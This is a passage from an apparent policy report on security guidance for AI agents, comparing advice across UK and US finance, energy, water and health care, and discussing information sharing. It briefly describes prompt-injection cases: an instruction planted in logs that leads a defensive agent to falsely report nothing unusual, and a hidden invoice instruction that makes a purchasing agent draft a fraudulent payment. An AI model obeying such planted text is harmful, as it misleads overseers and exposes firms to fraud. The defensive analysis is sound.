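A change of definition would cause more trouble than a change of name. Under the order, the president's science adviser must propose a legal definition of SI, including possible changes to the definition of AI. If the new definition covered more or fewer systems, a US requirement and its foreign counterpart could apply to different products even though their terms seemed equivalent. Wiley's lawyers warn of a similar divergence from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. People who write crosswalks would then have to recheck the scope of each requirement, which takes far longer than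 replacing an abbreviation.

### Caution or speed?

Differences in wording and numbering mostly slow organisations down, but organisations also receive advice that seems to conflict. The May 2026 guidance from six agencies advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. UK financial authorities have told firms to consider AI-enabled defences, and an industry letter in August urged rapid defensive use of frontier AI. A bank's head of security could read all three and still not know whether to install a defensive agent.

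The case for moving quickly is that attackers are already acting. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Only about a third of UK businesses have a policy of installing them within 14 days, and most would probably need much more automation to do it within hours.

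A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, goes further and argues that access to frontier AI tools will be needed to meet the new minimum standard of defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, for example to strengthen systems and detect threats. So the NCSC, one of the six agencies that recommended caution in May, is also promoting defensive AI.

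Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why defenders can't simply copy the attackers. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed the attack.

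Defenders also work on the live systems they are trying to protect. According to Martin, Chismon gave the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to connect from outside the office, and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between such disruption and an attack. He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

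He still recommended using AI in defence, starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. He offered five tests for deciding what to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A security team might ask how many systems an action could affect, how much harm a mistake would do, how essential those systems are, whether the result is foreseeable, and how easily someone could undo the action.

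### Separating reading from changing

Based on these tests, an organisation could reconcile much of the advice by letting an agent read a lot while tightly restricting what it may change. The table below applies this approach to five defensive jobs. The limits are illustrative and do not come from the NCSC.

| Job | What the agent can change | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise threat reports | Nothing | Run it freely; analysts check important claims |
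| Search a copy of the company's code for flaws | Nothing on live systems | Run it in a sandbox; staff review any fixes |
| Disconnect a laptop that appears infected | One person's connection | Allow it automatically, with a quick way to undo it |
| Add a firewall rule | Traffic across the company | Require a person's approval |
| Update the VPN | Everyone's remote access | Test the update first, then require approval |

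The first two jobs can't directly break the VPN, and they give defenders a lot of what the advocates of speed want, because much of a security team's work is reading. An agent that finds a flaw in a copy of the code at midnight saves time even if an engineer installs the fix the next morning.

However, read access has its own risks. Few documents are more sensitive than a list of a company's unfixed security flaws, and an agent that can also send data outside the company could leak it. Attackers can also write some of what a defensive agent reads. For example, an intruder could put an instruction in a web request that gets logged, and the agent reading the logs could follow it and report that nothing unusual happened. Even though the agent changed nothing, an analyst who trusted its summary might not investigate. The sandbox and a second source of alerts are therefore still necessary.

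The separation also leaves a disagreement about speed. In the CrowdStrike case from Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. If a company's only analyst is asleep, a defensive agent that must wait for approval may do little more than raise an alarm. Larger firms can pay for someone to be on call. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's August advice recommends that named people or groups take responsibility for agents in higher-risk uses, but a small firm may have nobody to take that role.

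The third job in the table is a reasonable compromise. Disconnecting one laptop for an hour affects one person and is easy to undo, so a false alarm is tolerable. An organisation could approve such actions in advance and cap how many the agent can take. Without the cap, an agent that mistook a routine software update for an infection could disconnect the whole company through individually reversible actions.

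Even with these limits, the May rule needs rewording. Taken literally, it means that isolating a hospital computer is never a low-risk task, even when the computer is spreading ransomware. Under a better rule, organisations would compare the harm from the agent's likely mistakes with the harm from acting more slowly. Using the agent will sometimes be less harmful, particularly when the action is small and the attack is fast.

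The NCSC's own plans fit this gradual approach. The "red" and "blue" agents it envisages are part of a project called Cyber Shield, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Chismon wrote that nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way while research continues. The agency is being consistent in pursuing agentic defence for the long run while advising against relying on it today. Organisations would find this position easier to follow if the agencies put both parts in the same document and said which defensive actions are ready now.

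### One common baseline, or several documents?

The disagreement over defensive agents is one argument for a common baseline, a single short set of requirements that the main authorities would all endorse. Whoever wrote it would have to settle such conflicts instead of leaving them to each reader. A baseline would also save work. A vendor could answer one set of questions for customers in several countries, and a small firm could follow one document without wondering what it had missed. Crichton and colleagues observe that many organisations lack the time and expertise to interpret existing guidance.

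One argument for having more than one document is that they serve different purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared several frameworks and concluded that they complement one another, with some covering risk management and others system testing or formal certification. A company might use NIST's framework to think through its risks and ISO/IEC 42001 to get a certificate it can show customers, so merging the two would not necessarily save it time or money.

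Organisations also face different risks. A power company has to worry about an agent that sends a bad command to a substation, while a law firm has more reason to worry about one that leaks a client's file. A baseline detailed enough for both would be long, and each would have to ignore much of it.

Competing documents also let agencies try different approaches. The NCSC's four levels of network access, published three months after the joint guidance, are clearer than anything on the subject in that guidance. If the six agencies had needed to agree on every word, the levels might have taken another year. But trying different approaches is useful only if somebody compares the results, and download counts are a very poor measure of which document prevents more breaches.

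The last argument is that a single document can spread the same mistake to every organisation that follows it. If one universal baseline had told organisations to rely on filters against prompt injection, an attacker who learned to get past the filters could have used the same method against all of them. Having several documents offers some protection, but less than it might seem, because the same agencies contribute to more than one. The NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate each publish their own advice on agents, and both worked on the joint guidance. If the two agencies share a mistaken assumption, it will probably appear in all three.

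A worldwide baseline looks unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. A voluntary security baseline need not involve one, but the speech does not suggest much enthusiasm for a global agreement. The countries that jointly wrote the May guidance are a more realistic starting point.

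The best arrangement is probably a short common core of guidance, with separate documents for everything else. The core should contain the controls that the May guidance and the NCSC's August advice (summarised by Damore in *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*) both recommend: separate identities, short-lived credentials, logging and a way to stop an agent. None of these depends on which model an organisation uses or what industry it is in.

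The core should not yet cover questions such as how much a defensive agent may do without approval, because the experts still disagree and the answer depends on what the agent could break. A bank may be able to reverse a wrongly blocked payment within minutes, but a water company that shuts down the wrong pump may not be able to undo the damage.

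## How do sectors adapt general advice to their own work?

The six agencies wrote their guidance on agents for banks, water companies and hospitals, so they could not tell any of them how fast to fix a flaw or what an agent should do when it breaks down. Organisations in the same industry often work out these details together. In UK finance, firms and regulators have done so for more than a decade, and they have published guidance both on using AI and on withstanding attackers who use it.

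### Who writes guidance for UK finance?

The Bank of England set up the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) in 2015, according to the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024). Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its services running, or restore them quickly, when something goes wrong. The Bank chairs the group jointly with UK Finance, a trade body for about 300 firms. Banks, other financial firms, the Treasury and the NCSC take part.

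CMORG is a partnership, not a regulator, and much of its work is planning for emergencies. *Keynote speech at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group 2025 conference* (Oakes, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise in which the whole sector had to shut down and restart after an infrastructure failure. The group also has procedures for alerting firms during an incident and for safely reconnecting a firm afterwards. When frontier AI became urgent, many of the people who had to agree on a response had already practised together.

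The guidance comes largely from the firms themselves. According to UK Finance's *AI Baseline Guidance Review* (2025), specialists from member firms carried out CMORG's first AI review with UK Finance, the City of London Corporation and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC. CMORG then endorsed the result. Using firms' own specialists should keep the advice practical, but a large bank can spare them more easily than a small lender can. CMORG's register of sector risks is also weighted towards large firms. According to UK Finance's *Financial sector publishes its collective view systemic risks*, the register's inputs include the main worries of senior executives at systemically important firms, whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

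### From office chatbots to frontier models

CMORG created its AI taskforce in 2024 because of concern about how quickly firms were adopting generative AI. The taskforce published its review of existing guidance in May 2025. It covers regulation, risk frameworks, technical controls, suppliers and staff education (FS-ISAC, *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance*, 2025). Among other things, the review prompts firms to settle who is responsible for what along the supply chain and whether their suppliers may use generative AI.

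In spring 2026 attention moved to attackers. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and build attacks from them, and released it only to selected partners. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos and as little as $50 with the cheapest models (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). The cheapest models would presumably fail more often.

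In May, CMORG brought together firms, regulators, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement the same month. CMORG had published its own guidance on frontier AI by 4 June, about eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

NIST, by comparison, has gone sixteen months without publishing a draft control overlay. This comparison makes CMORG look better than it should, because an overlay has to be precise enough for an assessor to use, while CMORG's guidance includes aims that two assessors could easily judge differently, such as strengthening risk metrics and leadership capability.

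### Weeks become days

In their joint statement, the FCA and its partners ask boards to understand the risks of frontier AI and to take account of them when investing, particularly where a firm runs systems that vendors no longer support. They say firms should be able to fix more flaws faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, limit what an attacker can reach, and recover quickly. Firms should also consider AI-enabled defences and check whether their insurance is adequate.

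According to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, CMORG wants firms to keep a complete record of their internet-facing systems, identities, AI systems and suppliers, with a named owner for each. It also wants them to agree in advance on emergency procedures for fixing flaws, and to use temporary protections where they can't install a fix immediately.

The most demanding part concerns speed. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that firms may have to fix flaws in days, or in some cases hours, instead of weeks. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the software behind a bank's online login. The bank has to find every system that uses the software, decide whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, test the fix, approve it, install it and check that it worked. If the bank approves changes only at a weekly meeting, it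 won't get this done in a day, however good its engineers are. CMORG therefore asks firms to decide beforehand when they would accept a service interruption to get a faster fix.

Hurried fixes can cause outages. Oakes said she had repeatedly seen system changes go wrong, because seemingly harmless back-office software can support something critical. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), warned that a surge of fixes could disrupt the financial system even if no attacker exploited any of the flaws.

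The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* review, from September 2026, reports that firms using frontier AI to search their own systems say they now find flaws faster than they can deal with them. They also rely less on severity ratings, because a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Several firms now give more weight to which service an attack would disrupt. The FCA gives no figures, so the review is better evidence that dealing with flaws is the bottleneck than of how bad the bottleneck is.

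### A firm's own AI and other people's

A bank that wants to use an AI purchasing agent will find almost nothing about such agents in the joint statement, which mostly covers attacks by others. The 2025 review covers the bank's own use of AI, but it discusses generative AI in general. The June guidance covers both outside attacks and the bank's own use of AI, and two of its points apply directly to agents.

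One piece of general advice is to govern AI as though it has privileged access. A bank following this advice would treat its purchasing agent like a system administrator's account, with close monitoring and regular reviews, even if the agent seemed to be doing only clerical work. Another is to design agents to "fail safely". This is easy to define for a purchasing agent, which should stop preparing payments if it loses contact with the supplier records.

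The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a forum the Bank started in July, where systemically important firms share their experience of using frontier AI for defence. One result was the Bank's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article on the harness, the software around a model. Firms in the forum were exploring the use of powerful models in isolated copies of their systems because they considered live networks riskier. They also had to decide how much information to give the model. A model that can read the source code and a map of the network finds more real flaws, but anyone who hijacked it could use the same information to attack the firm.

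| Document | The firm's own AI | Attacks by others |
|---|---|---|
| CMORG review, May 2025 | Main subject | Not the focus |
| Joint statement, May 2026 | Consider AI-enabled defences | Nearly everything else |
| CMORG guidance, June 2026 | Treat AI as privileged; keep an inventory; make agents fail safely | Fix flaws faster; reduce exposure; plan with suppliers |
| FCA and Bank papers, September 2026 | Control the AI that searches for flaws | Prepare for many more flaws to fix |

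### What "no new expectations" means from a supervisor

The authorities said in a footnote to the joint statement that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Read literally, this means that firms' obligations were no stricter in May than in April.

The existing rules, however, can require more of firms without being rewritten. Each firm must decide how much disruption to an important service would be tolerable and be able to stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" conditions. Bailey told Parliament's Treasury Committee that, because of frontier AI, more extreme conditions now count as severe but plausible. For example, a bank may have shown that it can restore payments within a day of an attack on one data centre. If its supervisor now thinks that an attacker could plausibly hit the bank and its main supplier on the same afternoon, the old test proves much less, and the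 bank has more work to do to meet the same rule.

In *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie tells firms to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat, and recommends that they record why they did or did not adopt AI-enabled defences. The authorities had asked firms only to consider such defences, but a firm has good reason to keep a record because it may later have to explain its choice to a supervisor. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) reported that the Bank and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

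This approach lets the authorities react within weeks. Formal policy is slower. Oakes said in 2025 that the Bank planned to consult on managing cyber risks later that year, but in July 2026 Bailey still described a consultation on the subject as upcoming. But firms can't tell how much they need to do under this approach. A large bank can ask the supervisors it regularly deals with, while a small lender may have to rely on law firms' newsletters. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, for instance, describes the September papers as a signal of the "direction of travel", although neither introduced new rules. The authorities could help by publishing one or two worked examples of an AI-enabled attack that they consider severe but plausible.

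### The American version

The US financial sector has a more detailed framework for firms' own AI, which the US Treasury released in February 2026 with a glossary of AI terms. According to *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the work was a joint effort by a committee of financial regulators and a council of firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that adapts security frameworks for finance, also took part.

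The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework turns NIST's general framework into 230 control objectives. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, a firm first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then uses the answers to help choose controls for that stage. A community bank with one chatbot can start with a shorter list than a bank that builds its own models. This is a sensible response to CSET's complaint about uniform advice.

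Financial IT's *UK Finance Firms Warn of No Shared AI Governance Standard* reports that UK firms feel the lack of something similar. The article is a vendor's press release, so it is hard to judge how strongly firms feel this, but the gap does exist, because CMORG's documents don't sort controls by how much AI a firm uses.

The most useful American advice on agents comes from FS-ISAC. Its April 2026 advisory made nine recommendations, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* makes twelve and draws on the experience of members with access to frontier models. Like CMORG, FS-ISAC wants firms to fix flaws within hours or days.

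For agents, FS-ISAC tells firms to separate the model from the authority to act and to have a person approve any financial or destructive action. The separation is in line with ASD's advice to put controls in the harness. FS-ISAC also recommends limits on an agent's steps, running time and cost, which would stop an agent stuck in a loop from running indefinitely.

FS-ISAC advises firms to install fixes very quickly, but also to delay adopting new open-source software so that someone has time to spot hidden problems. These recommendations are in tension because a fix is itself new software, and an attacker can tamper with it. A firm could reasonably install urgent security fixes at once and delay new features, but it needs someone who can tell the two apart.

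Federal supervisors ask banks about AI agents more than they write guidance on them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that the banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Yet Anand and colleagues found that three regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Banks can learn something from these questions, but they would learn more from knowing what regulators consider a good answer.

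### Energy and water: when the computer runs a pump

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as turbines, valves and pumps. In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber agencies, with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, published four principles for using AI in these systems. Under the principles, organisations should understand AI's risks, decide whether the job needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and make sure systems can fail safely.

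The agencies' guidance is firmer on some points than the financial guidance. It strongly advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also prefers designs that send data out of the control system without giving the AI permanent access to it. A water company could follow this advice by copying pump readings to a separate system, where AI predicts which pump will fail next and an engineer decides what to repair. An attacker who took over the prediction system could waste the engineer's time or hide a failing pump, but could not switch a pump off.

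CMORG's approach to speed works badly for energy and water companies, because a rushed, faulty update to a control system could cut off supply. They therefore have more reason to isolate a vulnerable machine until they can fix it safely. They also need a different definition of "fail safely", because a payment agent can stop, but a pump that stops may leave a town without water. The safe response may be to keep the last good setting and hand control to a person, who must still know how to run the equipment manually.

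Coordination depends a good deal on who supervises the sector. Large US electricity companies must follow security standards and can be fined if they don't. The US also has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and the federal government has struggled to oversee their security. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction within months after several states and industry groups sued. No one in the water sector can bring most of the industry together in one meeting, as the Bank of England can with UK banks.

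### Health care: when a mistake reaches a patient

In US health care, hospitals, manufacturers and insurers work with the government through the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a body somewhat like CMORG. In November 2025 its AI task group previewed guidance due for release during 2026. The group divided the work into staff education, cyber defence, governance, secure medical devices, and risks from outside suppliers. Devices have a separate part because hospitals face a problem that banks seldom do, in that they usually can't fix a flaw in an infusion pump or a scanner until the manufacturer supplies and approves the update.

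In April 2025 NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The guidance relies partly on clinical safety standards that long predate these tools. The manufacturer must assess how its product could harm patients, and the hospital must make its own assessment of how staff will use it. For example, a scribe might leave out an allergy and a tired doctor might approve the note, a risk that a security team could miss even if it protected the product perfectly.

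Medical regulators also have a partial answer to the problem of models that change after an audit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device describe planned changes, and how it will test them, when it first seeks approval. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The FDA process does not cover many everyday tools, such as a general chatbot that a clinic uses for letters, because these are usually not medical devices. Buyers in other sectors could ask for a similar arrangement in their contracts.

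### What makes coordination easier?

The table compares the sectors roughly, and there are exceptions in every cell.

| Factor | UK finance | Energy and water | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Strong, and helps lead the sector group | Strong for the US power grid, weak for US water | Strong on devices, patchier on hospitals' own systems |
| Organisations | A few large banks and many small firms | Large power companies and many small utilities | Hospital groups and many small practices |
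| Shared suppliers | Cloud and payment companies | Makers of control equipment | Makers of devices and patient record systems |
| Equipment | Some old systems, but mostly updatable | Often decades old and hard to stop | Depends on manufacturers for fixes |
| Budgets | Usually adequate at large firms | Often fixed years ahead | Security competes with patient care |

UK finance has most of the advantages at once, so the comparison can't show which matters most. The most important is probably a supervisor that helps write the guidance, because this gives busy firms a reason to attend meetings and take the result seriously. Having a few large firms also helps, since a dozen banks can agree on something that affects most customers. But a group that works well for those banks may produce advice that a small firm can't afford to follow.

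A strong supervisor can also make firms less candid. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its flaws to Gold Eagle, a US government hub.

Much of the guidance written for one sector would work in others. A hospital could adopt FS-ISAC's separation between the model and the authority to act almost word for word. The staged questionnaire from US finance would suit water utilities, which vary greatly in size, and the practice of keeping AI outside the control network would suit a factory. Deadlines for fixes and rules about how much an agent may do alone carry over less well, because both depend on what happens when a system stops.

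### When every sector depends on the same developers

Sectors that write separate guidance may still rely on the same few AI models, often running in the same companies' data centres. A bad model update could then cause errors in a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's AI note-taking tool at the same time. A newly discovered prompt injection could work against both, and an outage could disable both. Such an outage has a close precedent in a cloud failure in October 2025, which affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

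Shared dependence also weakens the incentive to look for problems. Suppose 50 banks use the same software, a flaw in it would cost each of them £50,000, and finding the flaw would cost £100,000. No single bank would pay for the search, although together they stand to lose £2.5 million. Aldasoro and colleagues make this argument about shared code and suppliers, and conclude that firms need to coordinate their scanning and share information. The argument is stronger across sectors, because a bank has even less reason to consider the losses of a hospital it never deals with.

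Since 13 July 2026, UK financial regulators have directly overseen four shared suppliers, designated "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

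Members of Parliament had asked the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The first list includes Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulators' powers cover only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Hospitals may benefit if a cloud company improves a service that everyone uses, but the regulators have no duty to ask for what hospitals need.

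Organisations can partly protect themselves by being able to switch models. The Bank's article describes a software layer that sends work to different models, and FS-ISAC recommends keeping tests and procedures portable. Preparing to switch is worthwhile for important systems, but a second product may use the same model or cloud as the first. An organisation would also have to test its agent with the second model in advance. If thousands of customers switch on the same day, the second developer may not have enough computing capacity.

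It is therefore safer to plan for a period without any AI. For critical financial services, Bailey suggests a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service. Hospital staff could practise writing their own notes for a day, and a water company could practise running a shift without AI predictions.

Sectors also need to compare these plans with each other. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey, as chair of the international Financial Stability Board, had told firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology. Banks need electricity and telecoms to carry out their recovery plans, and the power and telecoms companies may be dealing with the same failed model. If a bank's exercise assumes that the power stays on, the bank should at least ask its power company whether that is realistic.

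## What should organisations, AI developers and governments tell one another?

When a widely used AI agent misbehaves, the victim, the vendor and the developer each hold only part of the evidence. Four kinds of sharing would help most:

| What to share | Who has it | Who needs it | Why they might hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving deployed AI | The adopting organisation, and sometimes the developer | Other users of the product, the vendor and the cyber agency | Fear of lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment |
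| Changes to models and features | Developers and vendors | Every customer, before the change | Extra work, and competitors would see it too |
| Software flaws that AI finds | AI developers and security researchers | The software's maintainers first, then everyone who runs it | Attackers could learn of the flaw before there is a fix |
| Early access to powerful models | Developers | Software maintainers, security firms and essential services | Someone could steal or misuse the model |

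### Incidents and changes

An AI developer can learn of an incident before the victim does. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into doing 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring, and argues that AI companies therefore need to be part of threat sharing.

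Customers also need to warn everyone else. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice causes a purchasing agent to draft a payment to a fraudster, and the finance manager catches it. Nobody has lost money, so the company may have no duty to tell anyone. But other customers would benefit from knowing which product and model version the company used, what the agent had just read and how the attacker worded the instruction. The company could share all of this without giving its name.

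Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary, and all participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. The forum thinks near misses like the invoice should usually be shared voluntarily. It also warns that companies will say less in a sharing group if joining it could trigger a duty to report.

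Notice of changes gets the least attention, although it is probably the easiest of the four to provide. In March 2025 the forum's member firms signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A routine model update fits none of these. So far the firms have shared information only among themselves, so a hospital that wants to know when its note-taking tool gets a new model must rely on its contract or the vendor's small print. If vendors announced every change publicly and in advance, a dental practice with no power to negotiate would get the same notice as a bank.

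### Why firms keep quiet

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparing for AI failures has "diffuse benefits but concentrated costs". A firm that slows a release or keeps staff on standby bears the full cost while others get most of the benefit, much like a bank that pays to find a flaw in shared software. Mengesha mainly discusses how AI developers prepare for a crisis, but the reasoning also applies to a company deciding whether to report a hijacked agent.

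Suppose ten firms use the same agent and one of them is attacked. If it reports the attack, it loses 2 and each of the other nine gains 1, so the group gains 7 overall. But a firm that considers only its own gains and losses will stay silent. If every firm has one such incident and they all report, each gains 9 − 2 = 7. If they all stay silent, each gains nothing. A firm that stays silent while the others report does best, with 9.

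Now suppose the cost of 2 consists of 0.5 for staff time, 1 for legal risk and 0.5 for embarrassment. Different arrangements change different parts of it:

| Arrangement | Cost to the author | Benefit to the other nine | Does a selfish firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 9 | No |
| Legal protection | 1 | 9 | No, but it is closer |
| Anonymity | 1.5 | 6.3 | No |
| Legal protection and anonymity | 0.5 | 6.3 | No, but a small favour in return would be enough |
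| Duty to report, with an expected penalty of 3 for silence | 2 | 9 | Yes |

**Legal protection** reduces a firm's loss from reporting but doesn't turn it into a gain, so it works best when the firm gets something in return. For example, if a sharing centre's analysts help the firm clean up after an incident, and their help is worth 1.5, the firm loses 0.5 by reporting without legal protection but gains 0.5 with it, so it reports only when protected.

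**Anonymity** removes the embarrassment, though a court might still be able to uncover the author's name, and with only ten firms, the others may guess it. Anonymity also makes the report less useful, because readers can't ask the author follow-up questions. In the table, the assumed value to each reader therefore falls from 1 to 0.7.

**A duty to report** is the only arrangement in the table that by itself gives a selfish firm enough reason to report. If the regulator discovers one concealed incident in five, a fine of 15 produces the expected penalty of 3. However, firms may report everything to be safe. If a pointless report costs its author 2 and each reader 0.3 in wasted time, the total harm is 4.7, and three such reports cancel out the benefit of two useful ones. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters about as much as the size of the fine.

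Real firms are less selfish than the ones in this example. Security staff often warn their counterparts elsewhere because they want to help and expect help later. The numbers are also invented, but they show why warnings depend so much on goodwill when the law does little to encourage them.

### Agreeing before anyone has something to hide

Mengesha's remedies are precommitment, shared protocols and standing venues. The example of the ten firms shows why precommitment could work. Before the attack, none of them knows which will be the victim. If each has a one in ten chance, an agreement to report is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to every firm, so all ten should be willing to sign. After the attack, though, the victim would save 2 by breaking its promise. Mengesha suggests bonds that a firm would lose if it failed to act as promised, and in this example any bond larger than 2 would be enough.

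Shared protocols save time during an emergency. Mengesha's examples include the International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for countries to report an outbreak, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents. Firms that use AI agents could similarly agree on what counts as a hijacked agent and whom to call. A standing venue lets the people involved meet regularly before an emergency. UK finance has one in CMORG, its group of firms and authorities.

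He would combine these in a "Scenario Response Registry", in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a set of imagined emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans. For example, a bank might plan to switch to manual payments as soon as its vendor reported a hijacked agent, while the vendor planned to investigate for three days before telling customers. Each plan seems sensible on its own, but together they would delay the bank's switch by three days.

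The proposal has some of the same problem it is meant to solve, because writing an honest plan takes resources and reveals weaknesses. Mengesha acknowledges that companies often prefer to keep their intentions vague because vagueness gives them more bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. These rewards might be enough to persuade a large vendor, but a water company with two IT staff would probably need someone to write the plan for it.

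### The channels that exist

ISACs, the sectors' own sharing centres, are the most established channels. Visner (2026) told a congressional committee that the Space ISAC, like others, gets most of its money from its members but has agreements with US and foreign government agencies. This arrangement gives members a reason to trust the centre, but it also makes the centre's resources depend largely on what members can pay. That is a problem for local governments, whose centre, the Multi-State ISAC, relied on federal support that has since changed. In a letter on the Senate Democrats' website, a senator told the Department of Homeland Security that there could not be a worse time to undercut the centre, and asked for a national plan for AI-enabled hacking by 1 July 2026.

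The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI threats, in July 2025. It would be the first such centre not tied to a particular sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Seven months later, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that the plan was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that CISA's head of cyber security knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, had already argued against a new body in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that view, but it is right that trust takes years to build. However, the same prompt injection could work against a bank and a hospital that belong to different centres. A small team of AI specialists that supplied warnings to all the existing centres would address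 both points.

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for sharing information between developers. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, and the forum designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the firms share. The forum plans to admit other frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments. An adopting organisation currently benefits only if a developer uses the information to improve a product. Meserole (2026), testifying for the forum in June, recommended building on existing sharing mechanisms, which is another reason not to start from scratch.

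The US government's newest channel for reporting software flaws is Gold Eagle, the hub discussed earlier. AI developers and providers of essential services are to share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating each other's work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The hub coordinates fixes but can't order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the July launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the hub day to day or how it would protect the data. A company would want to know both before deciding whether to hand over details of its unfixed flaws. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the official promises were overblown,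 but that the hub could help organisations decide what to fix first.

A White House task force on AI has discussed encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, the agency that normally works with these operators, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could stumble without CISA.

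Most of these channels carry warnings about attackers or software flaws. None is clearly meant for reports of an agent causing harm by accident, even though another customer may soon have the same accident. A Senate bill from July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), is intended to improve the tracking of both security and safety incidents involving AI, which could help close this gap if it passed.

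### A law that keeps expiring

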